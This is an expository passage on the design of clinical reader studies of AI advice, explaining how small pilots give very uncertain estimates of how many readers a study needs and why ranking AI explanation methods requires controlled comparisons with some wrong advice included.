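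A pilot can also mislead researchers about how many readers the next study needs. If the benefit has a standard deviation of 6 points among five pilot readers, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 4 to 17 points. Even with unlimited cases, the next study could then need between about 11 and 260 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of 3 points.

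A general ranking of explanation methods is even harder to establish. Small studies usually test different methods on different tasks, readers and AI systems, so a method may do better because its cases were easier or its AI was more accurate. To rank methods even for one task, researchers would need to give the same AI advice with each explanation, include enough wrong advice to measure reliance, and test enough readers and cases to detect differences between the methods. The ranking could still change with a less accurate AI or less experienced clinicians.
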